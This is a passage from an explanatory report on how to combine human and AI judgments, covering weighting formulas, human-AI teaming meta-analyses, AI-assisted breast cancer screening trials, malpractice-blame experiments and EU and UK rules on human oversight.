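The model correctly predicted which scheme would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. To use it, a company can run a small trial in which people judge cases with known answers, see the AI's verdict and may then revise their answers. The trial gives *p*, *m*, *t* and *f*, which the company can put into the advice formula. The company should measure the tie-breakers' accuracy on disagreements directly, because assuming that they err independently would overstate how well the scheme works.

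The choice of tie-breaker also matters. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI advice, the least accurate third of reviewers did 17 points better with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third than with AI advice. With the roles reversed, the most accurate third did about 3 points worse than with AI advice. The bridge company should therefore have junior reviewers give the first verdicts and save its best reviewers for the disagreements.

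### Weighting the two judgments

If both judges give scores, the company can average them without calling anyone else, or give the more accurate judge more weight. The best weights also depend on *r*, the correlation between the judges' errors. Write *s*₁ for the reviewer's typical error and *s*₂ for the AI's. If neither judge is too harsh or too generous overall, the weight on the reviewer's score that makes the combined error smallest is

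(*s*₂² − *rs*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*rs*₁*s*₂),

and the AI's score gets the rest. In the earlier example of unequal judges, with typical errors of 10 points for the reviewer and 5 for the AI, the reviewer's weight falls from 20 per cent if their errors are independent to 6 per cent if *r* is 0.4, and to zero if *r* is 0.5. In general, the reviewer's score deserves a positive weight only if *r* is less than *s*₂ / *s*₁. As the AI improves, the reviewer has to differ from it more and more to contribute anything.

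*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much people and machines differ. People and image-recognition networks labelled 4,800 pictures blurred by visual noise. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while the networks gave a probability for every label. A statistical model, trained on pictures with known labels, combined these judgments. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Pairing a person with a network often worked better than pairing two people or two networks, but sometimes did not when the network was weak.

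These correlations describe how strongly the judges favoured each label, so they are only a rough guide to *r* for scores. The networks were also much simpler than today's AI judges, so the bridge company would have to estimate *r* from its own cases.

Learning how to combine human and AI judgments may not take many labelled cases. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) combined a person's label with a model's probabilities, using a table of how often people give each label when each answer is correct. On image tasks, they found that as few as ten labelled examples were enough to set the method up effectively. A company looking for rare errors would probably need many more, since ten ordinary cases might not include any.

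### Letting the more confident judge decide

Confidence levels give the company information about the particular case. Suppose the AI judge is 90 per cent confident that "1931" is sound (odds of 9 to 1 in favour) and the reviewer is 95 per cent confident that it is unsound (19 to 1 against). If their errors are independent, and the answer was equally likely to be sound or unsound beforehand, the company can multiply the odds to get 9 to 19, or a 32 per cent chance that the answer is sound. If the reviewer were only 55 per cent confident, the chance would be 88 per cent. Both results favour the more confident judge's verdict, so under these conditions the company can follow that judge and skip the arithmetic.

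The rule depends on *calibration*, meaning that verdicts given with 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time. If this reviewer's 95 per cent verdicts are right only 75 per cent of the time, the reviewer's verdict should count as odds of 3 to 1 against the answer. Combined with the AI's verdict, that gives the answer a 75 per cent chance of being sound. The rule would therefore have sided with the overconfident reviewer when it should have sided with the AI.

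Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested a simpler version of the approach used by Steyvers and colleagues. Neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models read two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and picked the real one. The researchers used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how much weight to give each judge's confidence. Adding a person improved every team of models, even though the models were more accurate than the people. Without the confidence levels, teams with a person did not reliably beat model-only teams.

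The researchers had avoided the best models and the questions on which models were furthest ahead, because a far better teammate might leave the person with nothing to add. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar benefit on a larger scale. In more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, mixed groups of people and AI models did better than either alone because people and models made different errors.

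Confidence was much less useful on a harder set of oversight tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave GPT-5-mini and online workers questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents and detecting deception. The AI was right on 68.9 per cent of the test questions and the workers' majority vote on 49.9 per cent. The best rule for routing questions by confidence reached 69.3 per cent, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, which the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. By comparison, Google DeepMind's fact-checking system gained 1.6 points by sending its least certain sentences to people.

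The workers were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could have reached about 78 per cent accuracy. The AI's confidence was no help in identifying those questions. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. An AI judge that has been deceived may be as confident as one that hasn't, so routing by confidence can fail in the cases where oversight matters most.

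### What the meta-analyses measured

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in *Hedges' g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between the averages of two groups. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

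The average combines two opposite effects. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the more accurate of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people in the same experiment were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

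In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. The negative average is therefore evidence about AI advice, but offers little evidence about judgments made blind and then combined by a rule. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, however, that the same analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023.

The problem persists with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and reported 1,955 results from 420 papers in October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, and these varied widely. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. In *Human–large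 language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

Two findings suggest ways to improve how people and AI work together, though neither establishes a cause. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found somewhat better results when participants learned whether their decisions had been right. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. People may need to see the AI make mistakes before they can use its explanations well.

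### When the AI is far more accurate

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why, legal and ethical reasons aside, a person should be involved if people can do no better than follow the AI. Even a second reviewer may not improve accuracy. In earlier examples, the AI judge was right on 95 per cent of answers and each reviewer on 80 per cent. At those rates, two reviewers who agree are right only 94 per cent of the time, even if their errors are independent, so they shouldn't outvote the AI. Three who agree are right 98 per cent of the time, but few companies would pay for three reviews of a fact like a bridge's opening date, and real reviewers share too many errors to be that reliable.

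Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which a much more accurate AI leads people to correct fewer of its errors. They found that a person and an AI can still do better together than either does alone, despite some automation bias, as long as they tend to err on different cases.

The person is therefore likely to contribute mainly in particular kinds of case. The AI was far ahead overall in Xu and colleagues' study, but in one of the deception tasks the workers' majority vote was right 83.3 per cent of the time and the AI 81.7 per cent. People noticed attempts at social manipulation, while the AI noticed technical threats. The company could send answers that might involve social manipulation to people, however confident the AI was.

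The company could use a less accurate reviewer as an alarm by blocking an answer whenever either judge objects, regardless of which is more likely to be right. Suppose the AI judge correctly classifies 95 per cent of both sound and unsound answers, the reviewer correctly classifies 80 per cent of both, and their errors are independent. The AI alone would catch 95 per cent of unsound answers and block 5 per cent of sound ones. Blocking whenever either objects would catch 99 per cent of unsound answers but block 24 per cent of sound ones.

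Berger and colleagues show that the company can also make the tie-breaker scheme more cautious by lowering the AI's threshold for objecting to an answer. At one extreme, the AI objects to every answer, so an answer passes only if two people clear it. This would waste money on bridge dates, but it may be worth the cost for answers that could help someone make a weapon.

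## Breast cancer screening as a large-scale test of different orders

Breast screening programmes combined two judgments and settled disagreements long before they used AI. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists assess each mammogram (breast X-ray). If either finds something suspicious, many programmes hold a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The share of scans that reach this tie-breaking meeting is called the arbitration rate.

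Screening also reveals many of the readers' mistakes. Further tests and biopsies show which recalled women have cancer. Some cancers that the readers missed appear later as *interval cancers*, diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Double reading leaves room for improvement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) cites German figures from 2011 to 2016, when screening detected about 70 per cent of cancers.

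Three large studies gave the AI different places in this process:

| Study | What radiologists know when they first look | What happens next | Do they judge blind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | The AI's risk score | The AI marks suspicious areas on riskier scans; any second reader also sees the first reader's verdict | No |
| PRAIM, Germany | Whether the AI tagged the scan "normal" | An alert appears if the radiologist passes a scan that the AI finds highly suspicious | Blind to each other, but only partly to the AI |
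| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Nothing from the AI or the other radiologist | The consensus meeting sees everything | Yes, until the meeting |

The AI itself judged blind in all three, because it worked from the images without the radiologists' verdicts.

### MASAI: a visible risk score

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a workflow built around an AI risk score. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the protocol. In that workflow, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score in their worklist and beside the images. They first looked at the images without the AI's marks, then with the marks if the score was 8 or higher.

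That first look resembles a human-first order, but the radiologist already knew the AI's score, and the protocol doesn't mention recording a verdict before the marks appeared. The second reader knew that score and the first reader's assessment. Second readers in the comparison group also saw the first assessment, as is usual in that region.

The researchers showed radiologists the score "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected that seeing a low score would lead radiologists to recall fewer healthy women, and that seeing a high score would lead them to miss fewer cancers. A radiologist who adjusts to a reliable risk score is using evidence sensibly, as Collins argued about AI advice in general.

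*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the comparison group, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in both. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the comparison group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial achieved its main aim of ruling out an increase of 20 per cent or more with AI.

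The AI also cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the comparison group. Most of the scans that no longer had a second reader were low-risk. Radiologists found only six cancers in the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. The saving came from routing scans to one or two readers, so a hospital could get most of it without showing radiologists the score.

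Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, based on a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent in both groups. But a radiologist who relaxes after seeing a low score will miss cancers, which doesn't raise the false-positive rate. The later figures on interval cancers are better evidence, but they cover the whole workflow, so they don't isolate the effect of low scores. The AI's marks could have helped radiologists find more cancers than its low scores led them to miss.

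Radiologists often overruled the AI even when it gave its highest risk scores. Their instructions were to recall women whose scans scored in the riskiest 1 per cent unless the AI was obviously wrong, but they recalled only 189 of 490 such women. Of those 189, 136 had cancer.

### PRAIM: an alert after the radiologist's verdict

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where two radiologists read each scan independently. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use software with two AI features. One was a "normal" tag, visible in the worklist, on the 59 per cent of scans in the AI group that looked least suspicious. The other was a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, which showed an alert only after a radiologist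 called one of these scans normal. The alert pointed to the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion.

The "normal" tag is an AI-visible order, while the safety net is close to a human-first one. The radiologist's first verdict under the safety net isn't fully blind, because a radiologist who sees no tag knows that the AI hasn't cleared the scan.

The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 (48 per cent), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. By contrast, the veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* changed only about 5 per cent of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. The German alerts were rare, pointed to a particular spot and required a response, and a missed cancer is a serious mistake. People who have committed to a verdict will apparently reconsider it under those conditions.

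After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group. The safety net's 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the safety net could account for most of the difference, although the other radiologist might have flagged some of those cancers anyway.

The tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among scans that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 women in the comparison group (0.23 per 1,000). Radiologists would produce this pattern if they trusted the tag too much, but the numbers are small and the two groups of scans may have differed.

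They may have differed because PRAIM wasn't randomised. Some radiologists used the AI software for scans tagged "normal" and switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to scans that had a similar chance of ending up in either group. The AI group's recall rate was higher than the comparison group's before the correction (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) and slightly lower afterwards (37.4 against 38.3).

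### ScreenTrustCAD: three blind readings

At a Stockholm hospital, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI judge the scans of 55,581 women without seeing one another's verdicts. A flag from any of the three sent the scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists could see all of the AI's output. Because every scan had three separate verdicts, the researchers could work out what different combinations of readers would have found:

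| Readers | Scans sent to consensus | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had passed, and the radiologists flagged 23 that the AI had passed.

Replacing one radiologist with the AI increased arbitration by 21 per cent. For every 100,000 women, it would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 consensus meetings. Even if both radiologists at a meeting spent five times as long as on an ordinary reading, the extra work would equal fewer than 16,000 readings. Arbitration hardly changed in MASAI or PRAIM, where radiologists saw some of the AI's output. This difference is expected, because blind judges should disagree more often, though MASAI also had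 fewer second readers to disagree with the first.

The meeting recalled 27 per cent of the women whom the AI had flagged, compared with 40 per cent of those whom at least one radiologist had flagged. Yet 7.8 per cent of the AI's flags led to a cancer diagnosis, against 6.1 per cent of the radiologists'. One possible reason for the lower recall rate is that the AI's false alarms were easier to recognise. Another, suggested by Dembrower and colleagues, is that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious nudged the meeting towards dismissing the AI's flag, a form of anchoring that blinding the first readers doesn't prevent.

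This also makes the 4 per cent fall in recalls uncertain. The people at the trial's meetings knew what two radiologists and the AI had decided. If a hospital replaced one radiologist with the AI, they would have only one colleague's decision to compare with the AI's, and might recall more women. The trial also couldn't count cancers that all three readers missed, because only recalled women had further tests.

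### A second reader who follows an AI or a colleague

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. The study used scans of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four second readers saw boxes that either an AI or another radiologist had drawn around suspicious areas, and could accept the boxes, dismiss them or add their own. For a random half of the cases, the researchers told the second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a person.

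| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's own accuracy | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy after the second reader | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Cancers caught after the second reader | 85.2% | 90.7% |

Second readers overturned the AI's errors more readily than a colleague's. When the first opinions were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final verdict were about twice as high after an AI as after a colleague. Second readers also corrected errors in 19.1 per cent of cases when they knew who had read first, compared with 13.6 per cent when they didn't.

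Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first because its own accuracy was so much lower than the radiologists'. The researchers had set it to catch about as many cancers as the radiologists, and at that setting it flagged many more healthy breasts. The second readers made up almost 7 points of a gap of more than 10. Their scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that had been correctly marked, all of them by the AI.

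A high rate of overturned AI errors therefore doesn't show that a pipeline works well, because a worse AI gives reviewers more errors to overturn. The second readers always saw the first reader's boxes, so the study compares two sources of advice rather than two orders. Its readers also suspected cancer much more readily than those in ordinary screening. At normal cancer rates, they would have recalled 208 women per 1,000 after seeing an AI's boxes and 168 after seeing a colleague's, while MASAI's radiologists recalled about 20.

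### When a visible AI misses a cancer

Large trials average over all scans, but smaller studies can examine the ones the AI gets wrong. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports their results for 14 cases in which the AI missed a cancer. Readers caught 71 per cent of these cancers without AI and 39 per cent with it. With AI, they also fixed their eyes on slightly fewer points per second, so they may have searched less carefully when the AI had marked nothing.

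Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar effect on double reading. Radiologists assessed 758 scans, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with the AI's output visible. The second reader never saw the first reader's verdict.

| After the consensus meeting | Without AI | With AI visible | AI alone |
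|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 67% | 86% | 96% |

Both figures moved towards the AI's own. After seeing the AI's output, individual readers changed 168 verdicts from suspicious to normal and 6 from normal to suspicious. The two readers didn't see each other's verdicts, but both saw the same AI output, which could lead them to the same mistake. The high proportion of cancers had made these radiologists unusually ready to flag scans, so the shift might be smaller in ordinary screening.

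PRAIM's safety net avoids this problem because it never appears when a radiologist has already flagged a scan, so it can't lead them to drop a correct objection. It can only make them suspicious of a scan they had passed. The bridge company could do the same by showing its reviewer the AI's verdict only when the reviewer passes an answer that the AI rejects.

### Reading time

Radiologists usually read scans faster when the AI's output is visible as they read than when they consult it afterwards. Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment of Lung*, reviewed 17 studies of AI for finding or judging lung nodules on CT scans. The AI-visible order (concurrent use) shortened reading time by 11 to 30 per cent, while the human-first order (second-reader use) lengthened it by 11 to 26 per cent. In the two studies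 that compared these orders directly, radiologists found about 2 percentage points more of the nodules with second-reader use. Gleeson and colleagues also describe concurrent use as faster, with minimally poorer performance.

Results for mammograms vary more. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds with AI, but *Sharper screening* (2025) reports no significant difference (30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without). The number of prompts may matter. In a study by Taib and colleagues, readers took 34 seconds when the AI displayed four or more prompts and 25 seconds when it displayed none, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

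A human-first order need not add much reading time if the AI seldom interrupts. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged "normal", 99 seconds for safety-net scans and 30 seconds for the rest. Even if the alert caused the whole 69-second difference between safety-net scans and the rest, it would add only about a second per scan on average, because the safety net covered so few scans. The 11 to 26 per cent increase in reading time in the lung studies applies when radiologists consult the AI on every case.

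### The trial that would settle the question

MASAI's radiologists, who saw the AI's output, found 29 per cent more cancers than the comparison group, while one radiologist and a blind AI in ScreenTrustCAD found 4 per cent more than two radiologists. These results don't establish that showing radiologists the AI's output works better than hiding it, because each study compared a whole workflow with ordinary care, and they used different AI systems, radiologists and comparison groups. MASAI's AI also decided how many people read each scan, sorted the worklist, displayed a score and marked suspicious areas, so we can't tell whether a version that hid the score would have done better or worse.

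Pooling the studies doesn't solve this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) gives a pooled estimate of a 13 per cent increase in detection with AI across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, with a confidence interval from a 17 per cent decrease to a 55 per cent increase. The review advises against using this estimate because the trials addressed different questions.

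A direct test would randomly assign scans to three groups. In the first, the radiologist would see the AI's judgment while reading the scan. In the second, the radiologist would record a judgment before seeing the AI's. In the third, neither judgment would be informed by the other, and a consensus meeting would settle any conflict.

All three groups would need the same AI, threshold for flagging a scan, number of radiologists and rules for sending revised or conflicting verdicts to consensus. The researchers would record interval cancers, recalls and working time, as MASAI and PRAIM did in part. They would also count the cancers that radiologists caught after the AI missed them, which is the best measure of oversight.

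These cancers are rare, so the trial would have to be very large. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists flagged 23 cancers that the AI did not, or about 0.4 per 1,000 women. If seeing the AI's output halved this rate, the standard formula for comparing two rates gives a trial size of about 115,000 women in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. MASAI had about 53,000 women in each group.

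The closest planned comparison is EDITH, a British trial. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres, with random assignment by clinic day. The *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes three groups. In one, two NHS experts read each scan as usual. In another, the AI looks for missed cancers after an expert has read the scan. In the third, the AI is used before the experts look.

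Equal groups would contain 220,000 women each, which should be enough even though assignment by clinic day makes the comparison somewhat less precise. But the register describes the two uses of AI as triage and replacing the second reader, so the groups will probably differ in how many people read each scan as well as in when the AI is used. EDITH could still help separate these effects if it records what each expert decided before seeing any AI output, and what the AI concluded about the same scan.

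## Who answers for the decision: records, liability and legal duties

Suppose a publisher prints the chatbot's "1931" in a guidebook, but the bridge actually opened in 1932. The company's records show that its reviewer approved the answer. To find out who made the mistake, the company also needs to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's verdict.

| Reviewer's first verdict | AI judge's verdict | How the wrong answer got through |
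|---|---|---|
| Unsound | Sound | The reviewer caught the error, then gave way to the AI |
| Sound | Sound | Both missed the error, and the AI didn't change the reviewer's verdict |
| Sound | Unsound | The AI caught the error, and the reviewer rejected its warning |
| Unsound | Unsound | Both caught the error, so the fault came later, perhaps a wrong click |

Without the first verdict, the company couldn't tell apart the first two rows, which call for different remedies. A reviewer who misses errors may need better sources or training, while one who catches errors but then drops the objection may need a different screen.

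The first verdict is also evidence that a person judged the case at all, and a list of the sources the reviewer opened helps show that the verdict isn't a placeholder.

### Mock jurors and the missed bleed

The order of judgments may also affect how much people blame the reviewer. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Researchers gave 282 people a fictional malpractice case about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. Before the patient could receive t-PA, a drug that can worsen bleeding, a radiologist had to check a brain scan for a bleed. An AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

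In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The others read that the radiologist had looked once without the AI and again with its flag, and had reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the participants told of one reading, 106 of 142 (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) of those told of two, a gap of 22 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). The opening of AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reverses this result, though the article later gives the correct figures.

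We can't tell from the experiment whether participants credited the radiologist for judging before seeing the AI's flag or just for looking twice. Separating these explanations would require a third version of the story, in which the radiologist looks twice with the flag visible both times. The double reading also didn't help the patient in the story. A hospital that adopted it only for legal protection might get hurried first readings, which would still take extra time. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, describes this trade-off between reading time and liability in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026).

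An earlier experiment by the same group, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, measured how the AI's verdict changes blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that more than 1,300 people judged two cases, the brain bleed and a missed chest abnormality. In the brain bleed case, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. That share fell to half when the AI had also missed the bleed and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. The double reading in the later experiment therefore brought blame back to about the level for a radiologist without AI.

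Blame also fell when participants learned how often the AI was wrong. Some participants who read that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of scans it clears that are abnormal. A third of them sided with the patient, compared with half of those who didn't know the rate. Bernstein says people who knew the AI's error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with it.

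That sympathy is reasonable, because a lawsuit draws attention to the one flag that turned out to be right. In the Stockholm screening trial, only about one in 13 of the AI's flags led to a cancer diagnosis. A juror who doesn't know such a figure may think any radiologist who dismisses a flag is reckless.

These experiments measured how members of the public reacted to short written stories and don't predict court rulings. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice cases settle out of court. The double-reading experiment used only one scenario and didn't test whether a first reading protects a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

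### What EU and UK law require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, in assessing people's creditworthiness and in some medical devices. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants would therefore have to comply. In the European Commission's text, Article 14 requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse the output. It doesn't require those people to judge a case before seeing the output. A bank might try to meet the awareness duty with an on-screen warning, but Google DeepMind's raters over-relied on the AI despite several such warnings.

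Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. One of the two people can be the system's operator, according to a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The operator will usually have seen the AI's match already, and the article doesn't prevent the second person from seeing the first one's conclusion. Two people can therefore satisfy the rule without either making a blind judgment. The Dutch fingerprint procedure goes further, because later examiners don't see earlier conclusions.

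The required records have the same gap. For these biometric systems, Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 12 lists the minimum contents of the log, including the time of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include what each person concluded or had seen beforehand.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Companies may organise their staff as they like, but they must follow the provider's instructions for use. A provider could therefore require the human to judge first by writing that into the instructions.

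Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most of the technical standards that would help companies comply were still unfinished. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A company that records first verdicts would already have some of the data for such experiments.

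The order of judgments can also affect whether a system counts as high-risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 6* lets a provider claim an exemption if the AI only improves "the result of a previously completed human activity". Another exemption covers an AI that detects departures from earlier decision patterns, provided it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A bank might hope to qualify by having its loan officers judge first.

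The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it difficult to exempt an AI that gives a second judgment from high-risk classification. Under the draft, an AI that checks a person's decision and offers a substantially different one isn't "improving" it. An AI that compares decisions with past ones may point out discrepancies but not propose a new assessment. Adding a human to the process isn't enough for an exemption, and a system that profiles people, such as one that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, can't be exempt.

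If the final guidelines keep this reading, they will create an incentive to choose the less independent check. An AI that looks for contradictions in a person's finished work could escape the high-risk rules, even though it has to read that person's conclusion. An AI that judges the same case without seeing that conclusion would probably fall under the rules.

Under EU data protection law, it also matters how heavily the final decision depends on the AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU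 relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal. A bank can't avoid the restriction just by having an employee approve an outcome that the score has in effect determined.

First verdicts could help a bank find out how strongly it draws on a score. Suppose its loan officers judge 1,000 applications before seeing the scores and disagree with the scores on 100. If the bank's final decision follows the score in 97 of those 100 cases, it would struggle to deny drawing strongly on the scores. If the decision follows the score in only 50, the bank has a better argument that it doesn't. The bank couldn't make this comparison if the officers saw the scores before judging. The ruling doesn't set a percentage or require anyone to judge first.

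The EU may still amend the GDPR. The campaign group EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states dropped a proposal to weaken the article on automated decisions. Negotiations were continuing in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. According to guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, a reviewer's involvement must be active and more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to go against the AI's recommendation. A verdict the reviewer reaches before seeing that recommendation would be useful evidence of meaningful involvement. But the statutory test doesn't depend on who judges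 first, so the involvement of a reviewer who examines the case carefully after seeing the recommendation could also be meaningful.

### When the record works against the reviewer

A detailed record can expose a reviewer to more blame. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, jurors find it hard to excuse an expert for missing it. A record of the first verdict could make this worse. If a radiologist wrote "bleed" but changed it to "no bleed" after seeing that the AI had cleared the scan, the patient's lawyer could argue that the radiologist had known the right answer. The juror experiments didn't test that situation.

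A company can reduce this risk by limiting who can read individual entries and for what purposes. Managers could see a reviewer's results across many cases with known answers, but not search single cases for someone to blame. Reviewers would then still have a reason to take their first verdicts seriously. The company should also tell reviewers that a court may order it to hand over the record, even if its policy restricts access.

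Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to agree with the AI defensively. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the juror experiments, told Penn State that radiologists who disagree with an AI and turn out to be wrong will have the disagreement used against them. When radiologists agree too readily, patients undergo unnecessary tests. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found a similar incentive in an experiment with 2,000 US adults. When an AI recommended standard care, participants held a physician less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it.

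Keeping the AI's result on file may strengthen this incentive. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, six radiologists decided whether patients needed a follow-up scan after a chest X-ray. When a supposed AI wrongly reported an abnormality, they recommended unnecessary follow-up in 86.0 per cent of cases if they believed the hospital would save its result, and 80.5 per cent if they believed the hospital would delete it. Without an AI result, the figure was 51.4 per cent. The wrong result therefore increased unnecessary follow-up far more than the belief that it would be saved did.

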